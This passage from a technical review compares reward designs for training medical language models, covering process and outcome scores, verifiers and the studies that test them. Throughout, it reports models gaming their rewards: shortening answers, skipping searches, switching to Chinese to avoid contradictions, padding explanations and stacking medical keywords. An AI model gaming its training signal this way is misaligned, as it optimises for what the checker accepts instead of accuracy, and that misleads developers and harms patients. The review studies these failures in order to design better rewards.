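MedCEG's largest gains came before reinforcement learning. The starting model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, averaged 41.0% on three tests of the kind used in training. Fine-tuning on rationales written from the graphs raised this to 53.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 56.9%. These are simple averages of the published scores. The paper gives the last two averages as 55.6% and 58.6%, which don't match its scores on the individual tests. On three unfamiliar tests, reinforcement learning added 2.6 points.

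When Mu and colleagues removed the chain score, accuracy fell by 2.0 points on the familiar tests and 1.3 on the unfamiliar ones, a larger drop than from removing either of the other two parts. Removing the whole process score left only a marginal gain over fine-tuning. Performance collapsed when they used the full graph of the rationale instead of the critical part, which they attributed to too much supervision stifling the model's exploration. So a process check doesn't necessarily improve when it covers more points.

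A panel of language models also rated the reasoning behind correct answers. AlphaMed, which learned from answers alone, and MedCEG both scored 75.4% on MedQA, but the panel gave AlphaMed 0.98 for logical coherence, on a scale that appears to run to 10. MedCEG averaged 8.64 over five criteria. Human experts' scores were within half a point of the panel's in 73.6% of the cases they checked.

### Fixed and adaptive weights

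A sum of several process scores raises the question of how much each should count. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, studied this in chess, where a program can check reasoning exactly. They taught models to write their analysis in a fixed form that states, for each candidate move, what it captures, the chance of winning and the likely continuation. A program compared every claim with the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The reward was:

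reward = format + accuracy of the move + λ × sum of (w × score) over the types of claim

With λ set to 1, the combined reward counted reasoning and accuracy about equally. Training on accuracy alone raised the rate at which a Llama-based model chose the best move from 21.5% to 54.1%, but the share of answers in which it picked the move its own analysis rated highest fell from 97.8% to 31.2%. With the combined reward, the figures were 54.5% and 98.5%, so better reasoning did not reduce accuracy. A smaller model showed the same pattern on school mathematics. It got 76.0% of answers right with outcome rewards and 76.3% with the combined reward, while the share of correct arithmetic steps rose from 65.8% to 90.5%.

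With fixed weights, the model quickly masters easy claims, such as whether a chess move gives check, and can then gain little more reward from them. Adaptive weights shift the reward toward the types of claim the model still does badly on. Kim and colleagues keep a running average μ of the model's score on each type of claim and set its weight in proportion to e^((1 − μ)/T), where T controls how sharply the weights differ. A minimum weight keeps every type of claim in the reward. If a medical model asked about allergies in 95% of consultations and about pregnancy in 40%, and T were 1, the weights would be 0.37 for allergies and 0.63 for pregnancy.

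The benefit of adaptive weights depended on the model's earlier chess training. It was modest for models first trained on 10,000 positions, but for those first trained on a million, the weights reduced the average error in the estimated chance of winning from 22.0 to 18.7 percentage points.

The method would need changes for clinical use because it weights criteria by difficulty, regardless of how dangerous a failure would be. Once a model asks about allergies nearly every time, the weight on that question falls, even though the remaining lapses could kill someone. If a criterion were vague and its verifier unreliable, the model's score on it would never get close to 1, however well it reasoned, so the weights would keep shifting towards the least trustworthy check.

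The chess experiments also compared exact checks with a language model's judgment. One model was trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores of its reasoning traces, and other judges rated its reasoning worse than that of the model trained with exact checks. It had drifted into thinking out loud, apparently because GPT-4o-mini scored a self-questioning style as if it were careful thought.

### Giving each step its own credit

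The four rules produce one number for the whole response, so C's good questions are penalized along with its bad prescription. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reasoning and outcome signals separate for longer. Its model answers medical questions by searching a collection of texts. Clinicians wrote 26 criteria for the five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear clinical question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. An automatic procedure then merged or removed overlapping and uninformative criteria, and a medical expert made the final edits, leaving 15.

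A language model judges each step only on the criteria that concern it. A search, for example, earns nothing for how well the model later weighs the results. The algorithm then compares the step with steps that other rollouts took in a similar situation, and combines the two advantages:

advantage of a step = outcome advantage of the rollout + 0.05 × process advantage of the step

Applied to whole responses, this formula would give A 1.05, B 0.95, C −0.95 and D −1.05, so it would reinforce blind prescribing almost as strongly as careful prescribing. The effect of the process score also depends on whether it is added before or after GRPO's division. If a developer adds 0.05 × P to the reward and every rollout has the right drug, the division stretches the tiny differences between rollouts into full-sized advantages. FaithMed adds its process term after the division, so the term stays tiny,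 though it would be the only thing separating A from B in a group where every answer is right.

The table gives average accuracy on seven medical tests for two sizes of the open model Qwen3.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 52.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 41.0 | 56.5 |
| Outcome reward plus one process score per rollout | 41.5 | 56.8 |
| Outcome reward plus a process score per step | 47.8 | 61.2 |

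A process score for the whole rollout added almost nothing, while scoring individual steps the same way added 4.7 to 6.8 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to off-step credit, meaning that with one score per rollout, an early search gets most of its feedback from criteria about later stages it didn't control. Comparing similar steps without scoring each one separately brought only limited improvement.

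The gain over outcome-only training averages 5.8 points, although the paper's introduction gives 10.8. It falls to 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger if they first learn from example traces written by DeepSeek's R1. The 4-billion-parameter model still met only 19.1% of the criteria for assessing its own decision.

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, go further in separating good steps from bad ones. On open-ended questions about medical images, they found that the earlier a trace goes wrong, the more likely the final answer is to be wrong. Their method, Medical Reasoning-aware Policy Optimization (MRPO), starts from an ordinary sum of an answer score, the share of valid steps and a penalty for traces that are too short or too long. GPT-5-mini marks a step valid if it agrees with a reference rationale or contributes to the correct answer.

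MRPO then changes the advantage, but only if the answer is wrong. For step k of K, where |A| is the size of the rollout's GRPO advantage:

- valid step: +|A|
- invalid step: −|A| × e^(1 − (k − 1)/(K − 1))

In a five-step trace, the multipliers for invalid steps are 2.72, 2.12, 1.65, 1.28 and 1, so a mistake in the first step is penalised nearly three times as heavily as one in the last. Applied to response C, the method would reinforce the four questions and penalise the prescription, which none of the four simple rules can do. When the answer is correct, every word keeps its ordinary advantage, on the theory that any flaws in the reasoning did no harm. This is the method's weak point for prescribing, because response B's omission did no harm to this particular woman either, and so would go unpenalised.

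As a side effect of the formula, a valid step in a failed response gets a bigger boost the further that response falls below the group average, so a sound step in a very bad answer can receive more reward than the same step in a good one.

MRPO beat ordinary GRPO on all four models that Jung and colleagues trained, but by only 0.4 to 1.1 points, with average accuracy around 30%. Their main result is that early failures fell from 58.6% to 13.4% of traces with an invalid step. An early failure is a trace whose first invalid step comes in its first 40%. These percentages don't measure how many traces contain an invalid step. GRPO alone accounted for most of the fall, lowering the share to 21.6%. MRPO lowered it by a further 8.2 points when GPT-5-mini, the judge used in training, marked the traces, and by 4.7 points when GPT-5.4 did.

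### Using the process check to choose the target

The process score can also be used to choose which answer counts as correct, rather than as part of the reward. *MAPLE* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on test questions that have no answer key. Earlier work on this kind of training used the model's most common answer across many attempts as the target, which fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

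MAPLE has the Med-PRM verifier score every step and gives each attempt the score of its worst step, S. It converts S into a weight and adds up the weights for each answer:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(S − β)))

Here α sets how sharply the weight rises with the score, and β sets the midpoint. The answer with the largest total weight becomes the target, and an attempt earns 1 if it agrees with the target and 0 otherwise. The worst step therefore determines how much weight an attempt has in choosing the target, but not the attempt's own reward. A sloppy trace that reaches the target earns as much as a careful one, so response B would earn 1 whenever nitrofurantoin was the target.

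MAPLE scored 1.6 points higher on MedQA, and 3.0 to 6.5 points higher on three other tests, than using Med-PRM scores to choose among an untrained model's answers. Training with the most common answer as the target gave 69.8% on MedQA, while MAPLE gave 73.0% when Med-PRM also picked the final answer and 68.3% when a plain vote did. Most of the MedQA scores are consistent with a sample of 63 or 126 questions, where a 1.6-point gap would be one or two questions. When a different medical process reward model replaced Med-PRM, accuracy on MedQA was slightly lower than with no verifier.

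### Should every correct answer beat every wrong one?

The gate, which reduces credit for reasoning when the final answer is wrong, comes from mathematics. Liu and Xie (2026), in *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to solve problems by writing a small program for each part. Hidden tests check every program and produce a process score, which counts in full if the final answer is right and at a quarter of its value if it is wrong.

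Liu and Xie chose the weights so that no wrong answer could outrank a correct one. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.25 for format, 0.25 × 1.80 for its programs and 0.75 if it matches its own program's output, a total of 1.45. A correct answer in the right format earns at least 0.10 + 1.50 = 1.60. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised accuracy from 43.3% to 67.5% on 400 problems, and the share of solutions that were right in every part from 32.3% to 52.3%. Liu and Xie did not train a version without the gate, so its contribution is unknown. They also note that the ordering applies only to total rewards. Their algorithm compares each program separately with its counterparts in other rollouts, so a good program inside a wrong solution can still get a positive advantage.

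A medical system, Gu, Zhou and colleagues' *Clinical-R1* (2026), gets the same ordering by sheer weight. Its method is Clinical-Objective Relative Policy Optimization (CRPO):

reward = 10 × accuracy + reasoning reward + 0.5 × consistency

The reasoning reward is 1 if the response has separate sections for analysis and conclusion, plus 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the analysis. The consistency score penalises stray text, such as words in another language. A correct answer earns at least 10 and a wrong one at most 2.

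With 10 × O + P, responses A to D have advantages of +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. B gets about four fifths of A's reinforcement until all the responses give the right drug, and from then on only the process score affects the advantages. Even then, CRPO's own process score wouldn't distinguish A from B, because it rewards how the reasoning is laid out and doesn't check whether it is sound. B could write "not pregnant, no allergies" in the analysis, cite it in the conclusion and receive the full 1.5.

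Even so, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with CRPO outscored one trained with GRPO and rewards for accuracy and basic format, by 53.1% to 51.1% on MedQA and by 58.1% to 48.9% on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions. Among versions trained without first learning from example traces, language-model judges found an average of 1.06 unsupported claims per MedQA response with CRPO and 1.21 with GRPO, compared with 0.69 for the untrained model.

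Neither the chess study nor the gate was tested on medical decisions, and it isn't obvious that the gate's ordering should carry over to prescribing. The ordering gives the right result for this woman, who is better off with B because B's drug should cure her infection and C's may not. But training also shapes how the model will treat the next 100 women, some of whom can't safely take B's drug.

The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as wrong. Suppose a fifth response asks the four questions, learns that the woman's period is a bit late, and asks her to take a pregnancy test before it prescribes anything. If the reference answer is nitrofurantoin, the gate gives this response 0.25 and B 1.5. Yet a doctor who waits for a test result has often done the right thing, even though an unfinished answer would be useless in mathematics. A careful prescription of trimethoprim, which can also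 be a first choice, would rank below B too because it doesn't match the reference answer.

Wrong answers in medicine also vary in severity. Amoxicillin might fail to cure one patient's infection but could kill another patient who has a severe penicillin allergy. When an answer could be dangerous, it makes more sense to rank every safe response above every dangerous one, however good the reasoning. Among safe responses, a lucky prescription shouldn't automatically score higher than a careful decision to wait. A developer could set the outcome score O to 1 for a suitable drug, somewhat less for a justified delay, 0 for an ineffective drug and −1 for a dangerous one, and give no process credit when the drug is dangerous.

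### Matching the rule to the error

If the error is a skipped question that the developer can name in advance, as in response B, the veto is the best of the four rules. It needs a dependable check of the consultation log and a model that already asks the question in a reasonable share of its rollouts. Until then, a sum that gives the process more weight than the outcome will reinforce asking, though it will briefly tolerate some wrong drugs. Instructing the model to ask first can get it asking often enough for the veto sooner. The veto needs the same exceptions as the precedence rule, or the model will learn to delay adrenaline.

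A model that asks good questions and then prescribes badly, as in response C, should get credit for individual steps, because under the multiplier or the veto it scores no better than a model that does everything wrong. MRPO's split between valid and invalid steps suits this error, provided the developer also penalises omissions in responses that reach the right answer. It is also the natural choice when one early misreading, such as mistaking the side of the body on an X-ray, invalidates every later step.

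When a model's reasoning tends to be incomplete, adding the reasoning and outcome scores works better than letting the reasoning check veto the reward. A work-up for unexplained weight loss might have 15 points to cover, and a veto would give no reward to a response that covered 14 of them. Coverage scores like MedCEG's give partial credit, but they need a matching penalty for invented findings, and a model can still exploit rewards that count supported statements. When the problem is how the model searches for and weighs evidence, FaithMed's results support scoring each search or appraisal by comparing it with others made at the same point.

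Weighting the outcome heavily and the process lightly, as in CRPO, suits tasks where the answer is what matters and the model's only problem is explaining it poorly. This is true of many exam questions and a fair amount of patient education, but not of a first prescription for a patient the model knows almost nothing about.

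## What a model learns when validated assertions count for more

When a process score adds up the correct statements in a response, the developer has to decide how much each one counts. A higher reward for validated assertions, the single statements that a verifier has found evidence for, changes how sure the model has to be before it states something, how much it says and how often it admits doubt. The higher reward can therefore have drawbacks, even though patients are better off with supported statements than with unsupported ones. The effect depends on whether the developer sums the scores, averages them or uses them to weight training text.

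### Summed scores make guessing cheaper

Suppose a verifier splits the reply to the woman with burning urination into assertions and checks each one. A validated assertion earns w, a contradicted one costs c, and the reward is the sum. If an assertion has a probability p of being right, including it changes the expected reward by:

p × w − (1 − p) × c

This is positive when p is greater than c ÷ (c + w). With w = 1 and c = 1.5, the model gains by asserting anything that is more than 60% likely to be right. If the developer doubles w to 2, the threshold falls to about 43%, so the model gains even from some assertions that are more likely to be wrong than right. The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to w, so a developer who doubles the credit has to double the penalty to keep it at 60%.

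For example, the model may not know where the woman lives, and trimethoprim-resistant bacteria may be common in half of the places she could live. Telling her that resistance is common in her area would lower the expected reward by 0.25 when w is 1 and raise it by 0.25 when w is 2.

A lenient verifier lowers the threshold further, because the model earns credit for any assertion it accepts, true or false. If the verifier accepts 95% of true assertions and 20% of false ones, the 60% threshold falls to about 53% and the 43% threshold to about 30%.

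Many verifiers can also return a neutral verdict, which scores zero, so assertions that are hard to check carry little risk. If the verifier would validate an assertion 10% of the time, contradict it 5% of the time and otherwise return neutral, including it still raises the total by 0.1 − 0.075 = 0.025 on average. Summing the scores also rewards true but unnecessary statements, such as telling the woman that the bladder stores urine.

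These thresholds apply when rollouts differ in many assertions. If the rollouts in a group differ in only one assertion, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the sizes of w and c, and the threshold is 50%.

### Averaged scores make answers shorter

A developer can avoid rewarding the model for true but useless assertions by averaging the scores instead of summing them. An extra assertion then raises the reward only if its expected score is higher than the average of the others. In the table, an invented reply to the woman grows by one assertion at a time, with w = 1 and c = 1.5.

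| Assertion added | Chance of being right | Expected score | Sum so far | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin is a first-choice drug for this infection | 99% | 0.975 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| A fever may mean that the infection has reached the kidneys | 95% | 0.875 | 1.85 | 0.93 |
| The usual course lasts three days | 90% | 0.75 | 2.60 | 0.87 |
| Resistance to trimethoprim is common in your area | 50% | −0.25 | 2.35 | 0.59 |

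The sum is highest after three assertions, which is about where a sensible reply would end. The average is highest after one, so a model trained on the average learns to name the drug and leave out the warning about fever. Raising w doesn't solve this, because it also raises the average that each new assertion has to exceed.

Averaging has the opposite effect on a reply that already contains an error. If three assertions are validated and one is contradicted, the average is (3 − 1.5) ÷ 4 = 0.375. Adding four trivial truths raises it to about 0.69 without correcting the error.

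### Weighted training text removes hedges

Developers can also use a verifier's verdicts without reinforcement learning, by giving validated text more weight when they fine-tune the model. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to write each possible statement about as often as it appears in the training text. With weights, the loss is lowest when:

probability of a statement = weight × frequency ÷ (sum of weight × frequency over all the alternatives)

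Suppose half of the training replies to the woman's message say that she has a bladder infection, and the other half say that she probably has one. A verifier can match the firm statement to a diagnosis in the medical record, so the developer gives the firm replies a weight of 3 and leaves the hedged replies at 1. The trained model then writes the firm statement 75% of the time, although the patients are no more likely to have the infection.

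Deleting the firm statements that prove false doesn't prevent this. If 80% of the firm statements are right and the developer removes the rest, the model still writes the firm version about 71% of the time. It does so even for patients whose diagnosis is wrong, because their opening messages look the same. If the developer trains the next model on this one's replies with the same weights, the odds triple again. Starting from equal frequencies, the model writes the firm statement 90% of the time after two rounds and about 96% after three.

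The same formula can help when the weight reflects the harm of leaving something out. If 10% of training replies warn against nitrofurantoin late in pregnancy, a weight of 3 on those replies makes the model give the warning 25% of the time, and a weight of 9 raises that to 50%.

### One medical model, four verifiers

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with four different verifiers. The model searches medical abstracts, textbooks and reference works before it answers a question. The verifier then splits the answer into assertions, compares each with the retrieved passages and marks it supported, neutral or contradicted. The verdicts score +1, 0 and −1.5, scaled by the verifier's confidence, and the process score is their average. The reward combines the two scores with the multiplier rule and subtracts a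 format penalty:

reward = answer score × (1 + process score) − format penalty

The answer score measures overlap with a reference answer and includes a small part for length.

The table gives the share of assertions marked as supported and the quality of the answers after training. Quality is scored from 0 to 1 by how similar the answers are in meaning to those written by physicians.

| Verifier used in training | Assertions supported | Answer quality |
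|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | | 0.538 |
| Meditron-3, a medical language model that picks the most probable label | 0% | 0.599 |
| A small classifier trained on clinical sentence pairs | 54.0% | 0.600 |
| GPT-4o-mini splits the answer and Meditron-3 judges it | 75.8% | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o-mini does both | 86.1% | 0.591 |

As the verifier, Meditron-3 marked more than 97% of assertions neutral, so the process score was almost always zero and the trained model learned nothing from it. One cause was a software limit that cut the evidence to 256 tokens. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the share of assertions marked supported from 0% to 35.7%. The trained model still did well because the set-up ran a verification step after each search, which led the model to put its answers in the required format whatever the verifier's verdicts were.

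With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the model found one shortcut after another, and each time the researchers blocked one, another appeared.

| Set-up | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini verifier, no safeguards | Cut its answers from 394 to 130 characters on average |
| Added a penalty for very short or badly formatted answers | Lengthened its answers to 216 characters but stopped searching in 98% of cases |
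| Added a bonus of 0.1 for searching | Searched in 96.6% of cases but cut its answers to 141 characters |
| Added a limit on the number of steps | Wrote 64.4% of its answers in Chinese |
| Added an instruction to answer in English | Stopped writing in Chinese |

Averaging the process score over assertions would help explain why the answers got shorter. Ji and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, a rare and fatal brain disorder. An 85-character reply made a single assertion, which the verifier marked as supported, so the reply got a perfect process score. The length part of the answer score stops rising at 80 characters, so a longer reply would not have increased it. The researchers think the Chinese answers avoided contradictions because the verifier's instructions assumed English.

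Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate verifier trains a better model than a strong one, but their evidence is weak. They trained each version once, and they accept that the gap between 0.600 and 0.591 could be noise. A separate run suggests that it probably is. In that run, they kept the verification step but multiplied its score by zero, which should have had much the same effect as Meditron-3's neutral verdicts, yet quality reached only 0.576. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, also trained with the classifier without collapsing into short or badly formatted answers, and 85.3% of its assertions were supported. The paper attributes the support verdicts to the verifiers themselves in one place and to GPT-4o-mini in another, which makes the figures hard to compare.

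The researchers also varied the weight of the process score. When they doubled the classifier's weight, quality fell from 0.600 to 0.545 and the supported share fell from 54.0% to 32.1%. Halving the weight also lowered quality, to 0.531. These are single runs too, but they provide no evidence that rewarding supported assertions more heavily produces more of them.

### Padding that a lenient verifier misses

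Nobody can compute the exact quality of a medical explanation, so a study of medical explanations can't measure how far a verifier's score differs from the true quality. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses access-control rules, which decide whether a computer system allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. There are 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features determine each decision.

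A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain decisions by naming the features responsible. Its true score combined precision (the share of named features that mattered) and recall (the share of a sufficient set of reasons that it named). The researchers trained copies of the model with different verifiers for 150 steps while the exact program scored every rollout in the background.

One verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. This is a common test of an explanation, but a model can never fail it by naming extra features. By the end of training, this verifier gave a score of 0.940 on test cases, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one explanation, the model named eight features when only three mattered. Training with the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

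A medical model could pad in the same way. Its note on the woman might list her age, job, smoking history, last dental visit and every negative finding in her record, along with the four facts that matter for nitrofurantoin. A verifier that checks for those four facts would pass the note, but a doctor would struggle to see which facts the prescription depended on.

A verifier that measured only recall produced the same padding, with a reported score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692. A verifier that checked only the decision gave no training signal in 137 of 150 steps, because every rollout soon got the decision right. Random errors did little harm when the verifier misread each feature 5% of the time, and the true score still reached 0.821. At 15%, the true score ended below its starting point in both runs. Plesner and colleagues found that training tolerates some verifier errors, but a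 mistake about any one of ten features can make the score wrong, so a 15% error rate per feature affects about 80% of rollouts.

### Testing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require training a model. The developer writes responses of known quality, including accurate, incomplete, padded and wrong ones, and has the verifier score them. The selection error is the share of pairs in which the verifier scores the worse response higher, with ties counting as half. The developer also checks whether the verifier's scores are on average too high or too low.

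Suppose a doctor ranks three notes that justify the woman's prescription. The best gives the four deciding facts, the second gives the same four plus two irrelevant ones, and the worst gives only two of the four. Every statement in all three notes is true.

| Way of scoring | Four facts | Four facts and two irrelevant ones | Two facts | Selection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of validated assertions | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
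| Average of validated assertions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Precision and coverage combined | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 |

Summing scores the padded note above the best one, and averaging gives all three notes the same score. The last row counts only relevant assertions as correct. Its score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the note's assertions that count as correct, and coverage, the share of the four necessary facts that the note contains: 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage). The padded note has a precision of 4 ÷ 6 and a coverage of 1, so it scores 0.80.

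In the access-control experiments, the selection error was 0.504, no better than chance, for the verifier that checked only the decision, 0.208 for the verifier that the model exploited by padding, and 0.090 for a language model acting as judge. The judge's scores were too high early in training, and the researchers informally expected the model being trained to exploit it, but the true score still reached 0.865. With GRPO, a verifier that ranks rollouts correctly can be useful even if its scores are too high or too low.

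Leniency still matters once a verifier ranks some responses wrongly. For the same selection error, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that scored too low. A lenient verifier can teach the model a bad habit by rewarding it, while a harsh one mostly wastes good examples. The researchers advise developers to choose the harsher verifier when in doubt.

The test predicts the kind of failure better than how large it will be. In ten further runs with other software settings and another model, training with the verifier that missed padding always gave a lower true score than training on the exact score. But the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. A medical developer would also need doctors to rank the test responses, and the doctors would sometimes disagree.

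### Rewarding precision and coverage together

At the Chinese company Baidu, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar combined score in *G-CARL* to train models that explain medical reports to patients. Their verifier searches drug labels, textbooks and guidelines, and an assertion counts as valid only if it is supported and relevant to the patient's report or question. Precision is the share of assertions that are valid. Coverage is the number of valid assertions divided by a target number for that case, up to a maximum of 1. The fact score is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, so a reply with one safe sentence scores poorly.

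Coverage in this formula counts all valid assertions equally. If the target for the woman is four, any four true and relevant assertions would earn the full coverage score, even if none mentions pregnancy. Xie and colleagues therefore add a checklist for each case, which a language model drafts and clinicians correct. The checklist gives more weight to essential points and subtracts credit for faults such as ignoring the patient's main worry. The total reward also includes a score for the format of the reasoning.

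With an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of supported assertions rose from 93.5% to 96.6%, and the share of checklist items covered rose from 60.7% to 72.2%. Training with only the fact and format scores raised checklist coverage to just 62.8%, so most of the gain in coverage depended on telling the model which points mattered. Removing the document search lowered the share of supported assertions to 94.3%. Three clinicians compared replies to 250 cases without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred the G-CARL model's replies to those of models trained by imitation or with a single overall score.

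The fact check accepts an assertion that doesn't conflict with the retrieved evidence, and when the search finds nothing explicit, it can accept one as established medical knowledge. This leniency helps keep the verifier from rejecting ordinary medical advice that no document states, but it also makes the verifier more likely to accept a plausible falsehood. Xie and colleagues could use Arunkumar's test to find out how much this matters.

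The same combination works for clinical notes, where the conversation is the evidence. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o extract the assertions from 1,000 conversations between doctors and patients. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of assertions in the model's note that the conversation supports, and recall, the share of the conversation's assertions that appear in the note. Because the researchers extract the conversation's assertions only once and store them, training doesn't need a separate reward model or notes written by doctors.

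An 8-billion-parameter model improved in both precision, from 84.4% to 89.9%, and recall, from 64.6% to 69.2%. On a second set of conversations that it hadn't trained on, its combined score for precision and recall rose from 75.3% to 78.8%. A variant that gave no reward to notes with a combined score below 0.6 did about as well after two passes through the data as the original after three.

The same tool provided both the reward and these scores, so some of the gain may come from learning what the tool accepts. When GPT-5 compared notes written before and after training, it preferred the later ones more often for completeness and brevity. The paper's abstract reports a preference for their factual accuracy too, but its results section describes the two sets of notes as almost equal in that respect. The trained model still left out about 31% of the conversation's assertions, and the reward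 treats every omission alike. If a conversation contains 40 assertions, omitting a penicillin allergy lowers recall by 2.5 percentage points, as much as omitting that the patient came by bus. A developer could give the allergy more weight, for the same reason as the warning about late pregnancy.

### Fact checks beside a rubric

A developer can also keep the rubric for completeness and subtract a penalty for unsupported assertions. *Baichuan-M3* describes how a simple penalty of this kind fails. If the penalty is the share of assertions that are false, the model can dilute its errors with true but unimportant statements, as in the averaging example. If the penalty is strict, the model avoids risk by asserting less. In training, a fixed penalty reduced false assertions but severely lowered rubric scores.

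Baichuan's developers changed both the penalty and the time at which it applies. They group assertions that mean the same thing and count each group once, so that repeating a truth in other words gains nothing. They also give more weight to assertions that are central to the response. The reward is then:

reward = rubric score − λ × weighted share of unsupported assertions

The factor λ rises with the rubric score, from close to 0 below 0.75 to one half at 0.85 and close to 1 above 0.95. The model therefore learns to give useful answers first and faces the full penalty only once its answers are good.

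The share of assertions that the evidence refuted fell from 4.7% without the penalty to 2.5% with it, and the share that the verifier couldn't settle fell from 3.6% to 2.1%. The HealthBench score dropped only from 66.2 to 65.1. The developers also examined the model's internal state to estimate the knowledge stored in the model, and found that fewer of the remaining errors contradicted it. They conclude that training mostly taught the model to stay within its existing knowledge and added little new knowledge. This fits the idea that a penalty raises the threshold for asserting something.

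The design can still let errors through. A false statement in a poor response barely lowers the reward under this formula, so the rubric has to catch it. The small model that extracts assertions during training finds only 73% of those GPT-5 finds, so some never reach the verifier. To save time, the system also reuses earlier verdicts for assertions with similar meanings, and the developers warn that it may treat two different doses as the same. If it has already validated "nitrofurantoin twice a day", it might accept "nitrofurantoin four times a day" without checking.

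Credit for mentioning medical terms is even easier to exploit. In *Beyond N-grams*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write X-ray reports, with a reward that included a bonus for each term used from a list of medical keywords. They capped the bonus to discourage repetition, but early in training the model still piled up medical terms. One report described abnormal shadowing throughout the lungs and also called the lungs clear. The researchers then gradually shifted weight from word matching to a language model that judged whether the whole report was accurate, relevant and complete. A measure of clinical accuracy reached 0.544, compared with 0.525 with fixed weights.

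### Credit that depends on the evidence found

Extra credit can improve a model when it depends on whether the model found the evidence itself. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained models to check general factual statements, not medical ones, by searching a collection of documents. The model labels each statement as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and lists its evidence. A correct label earns 2 points, but the reward multiplies them by a validity weight:

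- 1 if the model found all of the required evidence;
- 0.5 if it found more than half;
- 0 if it found half or less.

The model also earns up to 1 point for an accurate evidence list and 1 for correct formatting. If a statement needs two documents and the model finds only one, a correct guess of "supported" earns none of the 2 points. A correct answer of "not enough information" always earns both, because there may be no evidence to find. The scoring therefore gives a model with incomplete evidence little for a lucky guess and encourages it to express doubt.

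The full training method raised joint accuracy, which requires both the right label and the right evidence, by up to 30 percentage points. This gain doesn't isolate the effect of the weight. He and colleagues report from a separate comparison that the weight prevented reward hacking and kept training consistent. Larger models still tended to avoid answering "not enough information" because they were overconfident, so rewarding honest expressions of uncertainty didn't remove the problem.

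For the woman's prescription, the required evidence would be her answers to the four questions, so a validity weight would work much like the veto on skipped questions. The weight would also need an exemption for replies that ask for a pregnancy test before prescribing.

### Statements that verifiers seldom validate

A verifier can validate only what its sources cover, so a model rewarded more for validated assertions may learn to avoid subjects with little evidence. This is an inference from the reward formulas, and the following numbers are invented.

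Rare diseases are the clearest example. Suppose a supported assertion scores 1, a contradicted one scores −1.5 and a neutral one scores 0. An assertion about a common disease is right 70% of the time, and the verifier always finds the relevant evidence, so the assertion averages 0.25. An assertion about a rare disease is right 90% of the time, but the verifier finds evidence for or against it in only 30% of cases, so it averages 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1 × 1.5), or about 0.23. The model is therefore rewarded slightly more for the less reliable assertion.

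If the developer also penalizes assertions that the verifier can't settle by 1.5, the assertion about the rare disease loses 0.83 on average. *Baichuan-M3* penalizes uncertain and refuted assertions equally in training, although its evaluation counts an uncertain one as only half an error. The equal penalty makes sense when a model invents rare details, but it also discourages correct mentions of a rare disease that few sources describe.

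Medical guidelines can't confirm or refute what a patient wants. If the woman says she would rather avoid antibiotics unless she really needs them, a verifier that searches only medical literature would give no credit for respecting her wish. The reward that Jhaveri and colleagues used would count her preference among the conversation's assertions, so leaving it out of the note would lower recall. G-CARL's checklist can include it too. Developers therefore have some control over what the verifier can validate, because they choose which sources it compares the text with.

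Hedged statements are hard to validate because they are seldom simply true or false. If "this may be a kidney infection" gets a neutral verdict and "this is a kidney infection" can earn 1, the model earns more on average by dropping the hedge whenever the diagnosis is more than 60% likely to be right. The developer could instead have the model state a probability and score it with the Brier score, an old method for judging weather forecasts. The reward would be 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). For a diagnosis that is right 70% of the time, the model would then earn 0.79 on average by stating 70%, but only 0.70 by stating 100%. Stating the true probability always earns the most on average. The method needs a reliable record of who had the infection, and patients may find "70% likely" harder to use than a plain explanation.

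Answers got shorter in the experiment by Ji and colleagues, and rubric scores were lower under Baichuan's fixed penalty. These results show that models drop content when including it lowers their reward. An average quality score can't show whether they drop rare diseases, patients' preferences and hedges first. A developer could test this by giving the model the same few hundred prompts before and after training and having clinicians count how often each kind of statement appears where it should. The prompts should include patients with rare diseases, patients who state a preference and patients whose diagnosis is still unclear.
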